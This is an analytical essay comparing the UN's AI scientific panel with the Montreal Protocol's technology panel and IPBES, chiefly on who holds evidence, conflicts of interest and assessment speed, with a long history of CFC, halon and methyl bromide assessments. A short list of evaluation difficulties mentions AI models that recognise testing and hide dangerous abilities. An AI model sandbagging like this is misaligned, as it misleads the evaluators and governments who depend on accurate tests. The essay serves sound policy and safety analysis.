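# What ozone and biodiversity assessment panels suggest about a scientific panel on AI risk

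## Why AI risk is hard for an expert panel to assess, and why to look at ozone and biodiversity

Governments that face a technical danger often appoint a panel of experts to read the evidence and report what it supports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for the climate, and other bodies do it for the ozone layer and for biodiversity. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel for artificial intelligence (AI), the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the "UN AI panel"). It published a preliminary report in July 2026.

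An expert panel on AI risk can only work if its members can see the evidence and if that evidence still holds when governments read the panel's report. Both conditions are hard to meet because a few companies hold much of the information a panel would want about the most capable systems, and they replace those systems within months. Two older bodies have faced similar difficulties. The ozone treaty's technology panel has drawn on industry experts since 1989. IPBES, the biodiversity body, works more slowly than the ozone panel and gives governments a larger role.

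### Frontier developers hold much of the evidence

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Before releasing a model, a developer may test it for dangerous abilities, such as writing malicious software, and for failures of control, such as ignoring instructions. These test results are an obvious source of evidence for a risk assessment.

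The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July 2026 that AI companies largely design the methods used to evaluate their own models. Some laws compel disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft go through standardized assessment by independent third parties, and the panel concluded that without something similar, the assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel also reported that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

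The panel also reported how concentrated AI development has become. Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. So most governments that want evidence about a frontier model must ask a foreign company for it.

The 91% figure measures who builds models, not who can study them. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with suitable hardware can run tests on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the open-weight model GLM 5.3 this way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline experiment, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had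 not yet reached users. Epoch needed no special access to get this serious evidence of risk.

Outsiders can study closed models too, once the developer has put them on sale. The evaluation group METR bases its regular capability updates on public models. Outsiders struggle to get access to models before release, or to the internal workings of closed ones. The UN AI panel gave the example of a detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Independent evaluators can apply it to a closed model only if the developer grants them deeper access than ordinary customers get. Records of how people use a model after release also come from the developer, and the panel found no common standard for analysing them without exposing users' private data.

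Some questions on the UN AI panel's agenda depend much less on company secrets. Economists have found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show effects near zero. The panel read that difference as a sign that institutions matter, and more disclosure by AI companies would not settle the question. Companies' hold on the evidence is most a problem for assessing the abilities and safeguards of the newest models, which a panel on AI risk has most reason to examine.

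### Findings date within months

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines the results of many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) into one score. On November 9, 2026, the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, above the previous record of 169.

The scale has no natural unit, so these numbers mean little without the trend. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Among models without that feature, the pace had been 6 points a year. When the UN AI panel published its report on July 1, 2026, the best model on the index was Claude Fable 5, released three weeks earlier, with a score of about 162. Fable 5.2 came out five months after Fable 5 and scored nearly 12 points higher, a gain that would have taken about ten months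 at 14 points a year. This estimate is rough because the 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, and because Epoch has since revised its scoring method, which moved the stronger models by about a point on average.

The panel's next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Even if the frontier advanced by only 14 points a year, it would move about as much between one report and the next as it did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

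A higher score does not translate into risk, or even into useful work, at any known rate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. But some measures of practical work are moving faster than the index. Anthropic, the developer of Fable 5.2, reports on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that the model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

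Measuring each new model is also becoming more work. The UN AI panel listed several reasons:

- Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which then can no longer separate a very capable model from a better one.
- A model may have memorized the answers to a public test during training.
- Models may recognize that they are under test and behave differently, for instance by hiding a dangerous ability.
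- Methods for testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without direct supervision, are still immature.

METR's staff similarly concluded in November that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The UN AI panel calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they take a consequential decision, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late for the decision to help. For example, the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions about biological misuse. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to develop a dangerous biological agent, but the size of the risk remains poorly understood. If a government restricts models now, it may hold back useful medical research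 because of a danger that turns out to be small. If it waits for better studies, a dangerous model may already have been on the market for a year, and nobody can withdraw it if the developer has published the weights.

The panel called the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable". It pointed to tests in which models act inside working software environments, research on the internal workings of models, and monitoring after release. The last two need some cooperation from developers when the model is closed, so assessors would still depend partly on developers for evidence. Developers see their own test results first, and an outside panel that has to wait for a public release starts late. Earlier access would shorten the delay but not remove it, because some effects, such as those on employment or mental health, appear only after many people have used a system.

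### The Montreal Protocol and its three panels

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out substances that deplete the ozone layer, the part of the stratosphere that shields life from short-wave ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The governments bound by the treaty, called the Parties, put questions to its expert panels and make the decisions. In 2016 they agreed the Kigali Amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as well, which industry had adopted as substitutes. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide (王, 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, Xinhua news agency).

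The treaty has a good record. The head of the World Meteorological Organization said in September 2026 that the ozone layer has been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades. Weather made the ozone loss over Antarctica worse in 2026 than the year before, but NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, still judged the long-term recovery to be on track. The recovery alone does not show how much the expert panels contributed, so one has to look at particular decisions.

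Article 6 of the treaty is the basis for the panels. It requires the Parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, based on the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The Parties convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels report within a year of being convened. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide for new delegates and members, explains how three panels divide the work.

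The Scientific Assessment Panel, in which hundreds of scientists take part, assesses the state of the ozone layer and its links with the climate. Public agencies supply much of what they need, including NOAA and NASA's yearly measurements of the ozone hole. The panel's latest assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), carries the logos of both agencies alongside those of UN bodies and the European Union. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel assesses how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. Its members work mainly in photobiology and photochemistry, the study of how light affects living things and chemicals.

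The third is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which has the most to offer a panel on AI. TEAP advises the Parties on substitutes, exemptions and costs, such as whether a refrigerator or a fire extinguisher can work without the controlled substance, how soon, and at what price. Satellite observations can't answer these questions, and much of the knowledge lies with the companies that make and use the chemicals, which the treaty's controls affect. TEAP has therefore worked with industry experts from the start, under conflict-of-interest rules that the Parties have published.

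TEAP itself is small, with about 18 to 22 members. Governments nominate them, and the Parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. Most of the detailed work happens in technical options committees, standing groups of about 20 experts who each follow one group of uses. There are five at present:

- foams
- fire suppression
- methyl bromide, a pesticide
- medical uses and chemicals
- refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps

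When a question from the Parties needs separate work, TEAP can form a temporary task force that normally finishes within a year and may bring in outside specialists. So the Parties get a full assessment every four years and can ask specific questions in between. Under its terms of reference, TEAP may present information relevant to policy, but it may not recommend policy or judge how well a country's national plan is working.

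### IPBES and the usual model, the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses published research and other knowledge about nature for its member governments. Those governments run it through a plenary, which sets the rules on conflicts of interest, the role of experts and how reports are produced. A smaller bureau administers those rules. The experts weigh the evidence and write the assessment. Governments help define the questions, review the drafts, and approve line by line the summary for policymakers, the short version that most officials will read. An assessment takes about three years.

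The IPCC works in much the same way, and people who propose an expert panel for AI usually have it in mind. It appeals to them because governments that have helped frame a report and approved its summary cannot easily dismiss it afterwards, while the scientists remain responsible for the underlying conclusions. Oweke, who had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the UN AI panel as the same kind of institution as the IPCC and IPBES in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argued that climate and biodiversity both show that collective action becomes possible when scientific credibility and political legitimacy are in balance.

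But the IPCC has little experience of the two difficulties that AI presents. Weather services, space agencies and universities measure temperatures, sea levels and the carbon dioxide in the air and publish the results, so the IPCC's core evidence does not depend on the firms that climate policy regulates. An oil company can dispute that evidence but cannot withhold it. The IPCC's work on the cost of cutting emissions relies more on industry figures. The IPCC also has little experience of working quickly, since each of its cycles lasts six to seven years. Oweke noted that governments have found it increasingly hard to agree on the summaries as climate change has become more politicized.

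The UN AI panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held, a three-year IPBES assessment would span five to nine doublings, and a six-year IPCC cycle would span ten to eighteen. A panel on either schedule could write about slower-moving matters, but it could not describe current capabilities.

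The IPCC's long cycles do, however, leave time for extensive review of drafts, which is a large part of why governments trust the results. The UN AI panel reports every year and may publish thematic briefs, short reports on one issue, in between. Oweke pointed out that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny. The ozone panels are a useful comparison because they have had to give quick answers and defend them before governments, often with evidence from companies with a stake in the outcome. IPBES is useful because governments control it as closely as the IPCC, but its cycle is about half as long, and some of its subjects, such as pollinators, affect the interests of particular industries.

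### Four questions for every case

The cases differ a good deal in subject and scale, so it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. Who holds the evidence? It may be public, or it may sit with companies or governments that have a stake in the answer. Some of it may be confidential business information, which its owner withholds from publication on commercial grounds.
2. Who sits on the panel, who chose them, and do they include people who work for the companies concerned?
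3. How does the panel handle conflicts of interest? A conflict here is a current interest that impairs an expert's objectivity, or would appear to a reasonable person to do so, or that gives someone an unfair advantage. Remedies range from disclosure to recusal, which means keeping a member out of some part of the work, and to barring company employees altogether.
4. How long does an answer take, counting from the day governments ask to the day they can use it?

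## How company experts assessed substitutes for CFCs and halons, 1988 to 1994

In separate 1979 studies, the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences tried to draw on what companies knew about replacing CFCs. Both surveyed and interviewed people in industry, and a few industry experts took part in the Academy's study. Rand concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25%, whatever the cost, and the Academy put the limit at 50%. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, recounts in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) that people who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut industry's claims.

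Ten years later, a panel of mostly company experts concluded that the world could cut its CFC use by at least 95% by 2000. Substitutes had improved, but the companies also had new reasons to share what they knew.

### Governments set up a technology panel in 1988

The 1987 treaty obliged developed countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1999. It only froze consumption of halons, gases used to put out fires. In October 1988, before the treaty took effect, a working group of government experts met in The Hague and set up four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels merged in 1990 to form TEAP.

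Victor Buxton of Canada and Stephen Andersen, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), chaired the technology panel. Its organisers quickly decided that private companies had most of the expertise they needed, so they organised the panel around uses familiar to engineers: refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. According to UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), 110 experts from 22 countries wrote the first assessment. Parson writes that most came from companies that used the chemicals, and the others from industry associations, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. The organisers worked in haste and chose the participants themselves, with little political oversight.

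The first assessment panel had no experts from the companies that produced CFCs. Negotiators distrusted those companies after years of obstruction, but excluding them was contentious, and the Parties admitted their experts in 1990, after the first assessment. The panel still had access to what producers knew. Right after the working group's meeting, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) held a three-day workshop in The Hague, where staff from DuPont and Allied Signal, both CFC producers, spoke alongside refrigeration engineers, foam makers and the US Department of Defense.

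### Both assessments turned out too cautious

The panel called a cut "technically feasible" if companies could switch to a substitute or another process without substantially affecting the performance and reliability of their products. The answer in 1989 varied a good deal from use to use:

- Foams accounted for about 25% of the controlled CFCs. Makers could cut their use by 60–70% by 1993 and by at least 95% by 1995, if new chemicals arrived in time.
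- Refrigeration and air conditioning took another 25%. Many new designs could do without CFCs, but replacing all the existing equipment would take up to 15 or 20 years.
- Solvent uses of one compound, CFC-113, took about 16%, and users could stop entirely by 2000.
- Aerosol makers already had what they needed, apart from some medical products and minor uses.

The economics panel added that the first 50% of cuts worldwide would carry little or no net cost, so companies could meet the target governments had negotiated in 1987 almost for free.

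Governments used the findings quickly. In August 1989 Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, presented them to the Parties and proposed ending CFC production by the end of the century, according to UNEP's *Final Report* of that meeting. The Parties agreed to this in London in June 1990. A year later they asked TEAP whether an earlier date, such as 1997, was possible, and TEAP answered by November 1991. About 240 experts from 38 countries worked on that second assessment, according to UNEP's *Synthesis* (1991).

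| Assessment | What governments had already agreed | What the panel judged feasible | What governments agreed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | CFCs: 50% cut by 1999. Halons: freeze | CFCs: cut of at least 95% by 2000. Halons: no consensus, but a majority for a phase-out by 2005 | London, 1990: CFCs and halons out by 2000 |
| 1991 | The London schedule | Virtually all CFCs and halons out in developed countries by 1995–1997 | Copenhagen, 1992: halons out by the start of 1994, CFCs by the start of 1996 |

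TEAP said in 1991 that the first assessment had underestimated how early companies could make cuts, largely because industry and consumers had moved faster than the experts expected. By then, world CFC production was 40% below its 1986 level. Governments twice set an earlier phase-out date for halons than most of the experts had endorsed. In 1993, the fire-protection experts found that users could manage the phase-out.

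Use had fallen by 40% on average, but by 58% in aerosol propellants, 41% in cleaning agents and only 7% in refrigerants. TEAP warned that moving the end date from 2000 to 1997 could cost several billion dollars in refrigeration and air conditioning, up to half of it for converting car air conditioners in the United States and Japan. It also doubted that medical inhalers would have an approved replacement propellant in time.

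The panel was not responsible for all of the early progress. Britain halved its CFC consumption between 1986 and 1989, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, and most of that fall came before the panel had reported anything. The same entry describes a study that found Britain could eliminate virtually all its CFC consumption by 1997, so TEAP was not alone in its optimism in 1991.

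The forecasts are also difficult to check against events because the panel's work affected the events. An engineer who learned in a committee meeting that a rival process worked could then install it. Parson regards this as a basic difference between assessing technology and assessing science, and thinks a technology panel should aim for such effects. Some of the forecasts therefore came true, or proved too cautious, because the experts had met to make them.

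### Electronics makers found ways to do without CFC-113

Electronics factories used CFC-113 to wash off the residue that soldering leaves on circuit boards. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, used about a million kilograms of it a year. The company told the Hague workshop that it would halve this within three years and then stop as soon as it could, according to UNEP's *Executive Summaries of the Presentations* (1988). It was working on four approaches at once:

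1. changing the flux, the substance that helps solder to bond, to one with fewer solids, so that less residue is left to wash off
2. washing the boards with water-based cleaners
3. washing them with terpenes, which are solvents made from plants
4. using other solvents

A manufacturer that changes how it cleans circuit boards has to know that they will still be clean enough to work reliably. Northern Telecom therefore contributed to China Lake, a joint project of government and business to establish reference standards for cleaning the boards. A common benchmark lets one company interpret another's test results. Northern Telecom also called for joint research with government agencies, and for suppliers and users to test substitutes together.

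The companies did not share everything. Before an industry meeting in August 1987, an engineer at the telephone company AT&T wrote that he saw no difficulty in keeping its own processes proprietary while discussing the general aspects of any technology. His remark appears on a page about the *Workshop on Cleaning Alternatives to CFC-113 in the Electronics Industry* (1987). Cleaning was also fairly safe to discuss, because Northern Telecom sold switches and telephones, and a competitor gained little by learning how it washed its circuit boards.

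Andersen chaired the panel's solvents committee, which compiled these results in 1989. The committee found no single replacement for CFC-113 but many partial ones, only some of which depended on the new chemicals that producers were developing. Users could therefore start replacing CFC-113 before those chemicals reached the market.

Companies also spread the methods outside the panel through the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection. The group and the EPA paid for a solvent manual, and employees of DuPont and Northern Telecom contributed to the manual. Neither the EPA nor the companies would vouch for the performance or safety of any method in it, so each factory still had to run its own tests.

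By May 1993, more than 60 manufacturers from Canada, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the United States had stopped using CFC-113 worldwide. Northern Telecom, the cooperative and the EPA were also working with Mexico's government and firms to phase out solvents there. The solvents committee's next full report included 22 case studies of phase-outs (Andersen, 1994, in *Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*).

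Small firms were harder to reach. Many thousands of them used a related solvent, methyl chloroform. In 1991 TEAP thought developed countries could stop using it by 1995 if companies cooperated worldwide, but might otherwise need until 2000. Unlike the large electronics firms, which could afford to run four research programmes at once, a small metalworking shop had to wait for others to find an alternative.

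### Fire-protection experts sorted halon uses and counted the stock

Halons put out fires without soaking or soiling the equipment they protect, which made them popular for computer rooms and aircraft. They contain bromine, and a bromine atom in the stratosphere destroys 30 to 120 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. In 1989 the halon committee, chaired by Gary Taylor of Canada, knew of no other chemical with equivalent characteristics.

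The committee's members disagreed about what to do, and the panel published their differing views. Most thought that conservation and other kinds of fire protection, such as sprinklers and carbon dioxide, would allow an orderly phase-out by 2005. Some thought that, without new chemicals, users could cut their use by at most 60% within five years. Others thought it was too early to set any schedule.

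Much of the halon that reached the atmosphere came from system tests, firefighter training and accidental discharges rather than from fighting fires. Users could prevent most of these releases without losing any fire protection, and by 1991 halon use was falling rapidly, mainly because they had begun to do so.

The next step was to separate the uses that really needed halon from the rest. The US Air Force told the Hague workshop in 1988 that it would limit new uses to mission-critical ones. Fire-equipment distributors also accepted the distinction. Speaking for their American trade association, Hebert (1991), in *Essential Uses of Fire Protection Halons*, argued that qualified people could define criteria for essential uses and apply them with engineering judgement. The halon committee published its own criteria that year. In 1992 the Parties told countries that import recycled halon to apply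 them, and adopted a stricter test for making new halon. Under this test, a use had to meet four conditions:

1. It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
2. It has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.
3. The user has taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and any emissions.
4. Existing stocks of banked or recycled halon cannot supply it in sufficient quantity and quality.

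The fourth condition came from the committee's work on the halon bank, its term for all the halon already in cylinders and fire systems. When a building replaces its system, someone can recover the gas and sell it to a user who still needs it. In 1991 the committee estimated that the bank of halon 1301, used mainly in fixed systems, might maintain existing systems for up to 45 years after production ended, and might also supply most essential new uses for up to 30 years. But nobody had yet shown that managing such a bank would work.

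Governments had until May 15, 1993 to request exemptions for 1994. According to UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993), they requested less than 200 tonnes of halon 1301, while owners would retire about 5,400 tonnes from service in 1994. They also requested about 85 tonnes of halon 1211, common in portable extinguishers, while 1,200 tonnes were available for recycling. In July, the committee unanimously recommended granting no exemptions. Military organisations in Russia, Sweden, Britain and the United States had not asked for any, and neither had any aircraft manufacturer.

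The applications contained too little information for a detailed analysis of the fire risks, and the committee did not decide whether any particular use was essential. The stock of halon was large enough to justify refusal either way, and the committee could estimate that stock itself. When users of the pesticide methyl bromide later applied for exemptions, the applicants held much more of the evidence needed for a decision. The halon experts also had a tactical reason to refuse, because they feared that nobody would organise the recycling if they exempted even users with important needs.

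### Why firms told the panel what they knew

Parson argues that the 1987 treaty made it in companies' interest to send their best engineers to help write restrictions on their own business. Countries such as the United States had already stopped using CFCs in most aerosols, the one large use that was easy to replace, so the agreed cuts would fall on refrigerators, foams and electronics. Companies in these industries needed substitutes that worked, and they expected governments to tighten the rules further. The committees gave them a larger group of specialists than any one firm could assemble, and protection from antitrust law, which can make talks between competitors risky.

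They also learned which markets were about to open, and individual engineers gained standing among their peers. Parson, who drew on interviews and archives for his book *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, considers the approaching regulation the most important reason, especially in the early years.

Producers of substitutes had a more direct interest. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, announced in March 1988 that it would phase out production. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) describes nearly two decades of evasion before that decision. By October, DuPont had approved a plant costing more than $25 million to make HFC-134a, a substitute for the CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Toxicity results would not arrive until just before the plant started up. DuPont expected to spend more than $1 billion on restructuring in the United States alone.

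The new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained on sale. DuPont told the workshop in The Hague that its efforts would be "insignificant without global cooperation" and asked governments for a worldwide phase-out. A company that needs a phase-out to sell its substitutes will readily explain what they can do, but it may also exaggerate how soon they will be ready.

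Parson's answer is that the panel's organisers chose people with overlapping expertise and conflicting interests. Makers of competing substitutes could spot each other's weak claims, and user firms, which would pay for switching too soon, could challenge any maker's claims. The halon committee's published split suggests that members did not simply defer to one another. Parson also describes two situations in which the method failed. Companies that thought they could block further controls sent few serious participants, and the reports were weak. Experts also withheld information when a judgement could determine whether their own firm succeeded or failed.

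The comparison with 1979 supports his emphasis on regulation. Industry took part then too, but it did not face binding cuts, and the studies repeated its position. Regulation was not the only difference, though. By 1988 scientists had also found the Antarctic ozone hole and linked it to CFCs, and DuPont had made its decision seven months before the panels existed.

Canan and Reichman (2002), in *Ozone Connections*, instead stress the personal networks among the experts. In their account, the experts learned to recognise each other's complementary knowledge, became advocates for protecting the ozone layer at some risk to their careers, and had enough independence from politicians to do the job. This is compatible with Parson's account if regulation led the experts to take part and trust then made them frank with each other.

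Falkner (2005) argues that the conversion plans of user industries and the solutions offered by CFC producers shaped the pattern and speed of the phase-out, an influence he calls "technological power". On this view, when the panel reported what was feasible, it was partly reporting what companies had decided to develop. That would explain why its forecasts were useful to governments, but it also means the panel might have overlooked technologies that companies had decided against.

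### Did the panel favour HCFCs and HFCs?

Critics made this complaint about refrigerants in particular, saying that chemical producers' experts had steered the panel towards the two families of replacements that producers offered. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still damage the ozone layer, but the main ones do only about 2–11% as much harm per kilogram as CFC-11, a standard CFC. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage the ozone layer but can warm the climate. The alternatives without fluorine included ammonia and hydrocarbons such as propane. These are cheap, and no chemical company could expect to sell them at several times the price of CFCs.

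The panel's own documents partly support the charge. Hans Haukas, a Norwegian refrigeration engineer, told the workshop in 1988 that ammonia and propane were well known, reliable and in vital respects better refrigerants than CFCs. Another speaker noted that engineers were discussing flammable refrigerants for household refrigerators, which are sealed and hold very little refrigerant. A year later the panel called HCFCs and HFCs essential for early cuts in CFCs, and took its forecast of their market share from the chemical industry. In 1991 it expected HCFCs and HFCs to replace 90% of the CFCs then used as refrigerants and ammonia to replace the other 10%, leaving no share for hydrocarbons such as propane.

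By 1993 German shops were selling small refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons. TEAP attributed the interest in them to regulators and campaign groups, and listed concerns about flammability, stability and efficiency. It also complained that criticism of HFC-134a as a greenhouse gas was unsettling users considering switching to it. That was an odd worry for a technical panel. The producers shared it because their new plants were running below capacity.

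Defenders of the panel can point out that no CFC producer's expert sat on it in 1989, but a borrowed forecast could bias its work as much as a member could. Their better argument is that, in the same forecast, HCFCs and HFCs would take at most 40% of the old CFC market and other products and processes would take the rest. For solvents and aerosols, the panel readily recommended water, hydrocarbons and processes that needed no cleaning. Haukas himself became a co-chair of the refrigeration committee for the second assessment. In 1991 TEAP advised using HCFCs only where nothing else was available, and judged that countries could phase them out between 2010 and 2030.

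The safety warnings also had some basis. In 1993, TEAP warned specifically about used refrigerators that traders had refilled with propane and shipped to Africa and the Middle East. A buyer may not know that a refrigerator built for a non-flammable gas now contains a flammable one. TEAP also argued in 1991 that a refrigerator's electricity use mattered more for the climate than the gas it leaked, so a less efficient substitute could do more harm overall.

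Even so, the panel seems to have underrated hydrocarbons for new household refrigerators, where they later became common. Andersen, who co-chaired TEAP at the time, recently co-wrote a paper, *Business Opportunities from European Union and United States Regulations Requiring Climate-Friendly Refrigerants*, that counts hydrocarbons among the refrigerants with the lowest lifetime carbon footprint. Governments have since had to restrict both families of substitutes, first with a phase-out of HCFCs and then with the Kigali Amendment on HFCs.

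It is harder to say that producers' staff caused the tilt. The panel wrote by consensus, so its text does not record who argued for what, and engineers at appliance companies had their own reasons to prefer a non-flammable gas that needed few changes to their designs. Rival interests can balance each other only if they are present. DuPont's competitors could challenge its claims about HFC-134a, but most of them also sold fluorinated chemicals, and hardly anyone in the industry made a living promoting propane.

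## Methyl bromide exemptions, where applicants held the evidence

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers inject into soil before planting to kill insects, weeds, fungi and tiny worms called nematodes. It also kills pests in stored grain, timber and shipping crates. *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Morrissey, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, put world production in 1991 at 66,000 tonnes, of which the United States made 25,500. About 80% went into the soil, and roughly half of that escaped into the air.

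The Parties added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992. In 1997 they agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by January 1, 2005, and developing countries followed in 2015. The Parties exempted pest treatment of goods in international trade and "critical uses".

The critical-use exemptions put TEAP in a harder position than its work on solvents and halons had. Electronics firms shared what they knew about replacing CFC-113 because they needed a replacement. A strawberry grower who applied for an exemption could keep using methyl bromide only if no alternative worked on the farm. The grower had most of the evidence about this, and an incentive to report that the alternatives failed. A frontier developer has a similar incentive when it reports test results for a model it wants to sell.

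### The test for a critical use

The conditions are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, which the Parties adopted in 1997. (The secretariat is the treaty's administrative office.) A use is critical only if the government asking for the exemption determines that:

- losing methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption
- users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops and circumstances

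The Parties should then allow new production for that use only if:

- users have taken all feasible steps to use less and to release less
- existing stocks cannot supply enough, bearing in mind that developing countries need some too
- the country is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved

TEAP's mandate is to review all of these conditions except market disruption, which the government seeking the exemption judges for itself. The decision sets no minimum size for a disruption. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006), the rule that put the 2007 exemption into effect, estimated that the exemption was worth $20–30 million a year to American users. California's strawberry crop alone was worth more than $1 billion a year. Particular growers could still have lost heavily without the exemption, but the estimate raises the question of whether the market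 as a whole would have been disrupted.

The committee did have to judge whether an alternative was economically feasible, with little guidance from the decision. A grower can almost always do without methyl bromide by accepting a lower yield or more labour. In 2004 the Parties listed figures the committee should look at, such as differences in yield per hectare and changes in a grower's net revenue, but they didn't say how much revenue a grower had to lose before an alternative counted as infeasible.

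### How growers' data became an exemption

An application passed through five stages:

1. Growers applied to their own government, alone or as a group facing the same conditions. They supplied data on the alternatives, on how much methyl bromide they used, and on their research and efforts to cut emissions.
2. The government decided which applications to support and nominated an amount for each use.
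3. TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviewed the nomination, put questions to the government and proposed an amount, which TEAP sent to the Parties.
4. The Parties decided.
5. The government shared out the approved amount at home.

In the United States, EPA biologists and economists screened the applications and compared them with government and academic research. EPA estimated that the applications for 2005 covered about 3,200 farms and firms, most of them through industry groups.

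The committee had its own sources, including published field trials and the experience of countries that had already stopped using methyl bromide. But growers could reply that a result from one place proved little about another. Commenters on the 2007 rule told EPA that alternatives did not work equally well everywhere, even on the same crop, because so many variables were involved. The objection is fair, but it also favors applicants, since only they have tried anything on the land in question.

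The process was slow, though the committee's review was a fairly small part of it. The United States submitted its nomination for 2007 on January 31, 2005. The committee sent questions in March and June, the government answered in April and August, and the Parties decided in December. EPA then took a year to finish its rule. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a full round takes up to three years, so growers' evidence about alternatives could be three years old by the time they used the gas.

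The same page lists what the United States asked for and what it got, as a share of its 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes:

| Year of use | US government nominated | Parties approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% (about 10,000 t) | 37% (about 9,600 t) |
| 2006 | 35% (about 8,900 t) | 32% (about 8,200 t) |
| 2007 | 29% (about 7,400 t) | 26% (6,749 t) |
| 2010 | 13.4% (about 3,400 t) | 12.7% (about 3,200 t) |
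| 2013 | 2.5% (about 640 t) | 2.2% (about 560 t) |

For each year from 2005 to 2013, the Parties approved between 86% and 95% of the American request. EPA said the 2007 amounts were TEAP recommendations that the Parties had agreed to, and that TEAP had worked from US data reflecting growers' recent use. So the recommendation started from existing use, and the committee had to find reasons to go lower.

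The approval rate could be high even if the committee was strict, because EPA had already rejected some applications and a government that expects hard questions may ask for less. Still, the amounts that the committee and the Parties cut were small compared with the yearly fall in US requests.

### Governments deadlocked in 2003

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2006), a US appeals court opinion, describes the first round of exemption requests. EPA invited applications in May 2002, and in February 2003 the United States nominated about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses in 2005, the largest request from any country. TEAP and its committee reviewed all the nominations and made recommendations, but the Parties could not agree in Nairobi that November.

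Some delegates doubted that the United States needed so much methyl bromide. American production had fallen to 25% of its 1991 peak, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group (NRDC 2004), so an exemption for 39% could let production rise again in the year of the phase-out.

In March 2004 the Parties held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal, the first in the treaty's history, and reached a deal. The deal gave the United States 8,942 tonnes, about 10% less than it had asked for. Companies could make or import 7,659 tonnes of this, and the other 1,283 would come from stocks. The Parties later added about 640 tonnes. The limit on new production alone, 30% of the baseline, was above the level NRDC had reported.

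The deadlock was partly political. Morrissey reports that President Bush and some members of Congress considered taking the United States out of the treaty when its supply of methyl bromide looked uncertain. A later bill in Congress would have supported continued production whether or not the Parties approved. Better evidence from the committee might have narrowed the argument over what growers needed, but it couldn't have removed the threat that the United States would leave the treaty or defy it.

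The United States also wanted exemptions lasting several years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/3* records that the Parties agreed to study the idea, but they had already asked TEAP to review nominations annually. Annual review mattered because a country had to justify its remaining use again each year while alternatives improved.

### The Parties rewrote the committee's working methods

The Montreal meeting also ordered a review of how the committee worked, and the Parties adopted the results in November 2004 as decision XVI/4. The details are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* to that meeting's report.

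The burden of proof stayed with the nominating government. If a nomination contained too little information, the committee was to class it as "unable to assess" and explain what was missing. The committee therefore did not have to show that an alternative would work on a farm it knew nothing about, and the government did not get its exemption by submitting an incomplete nomination.

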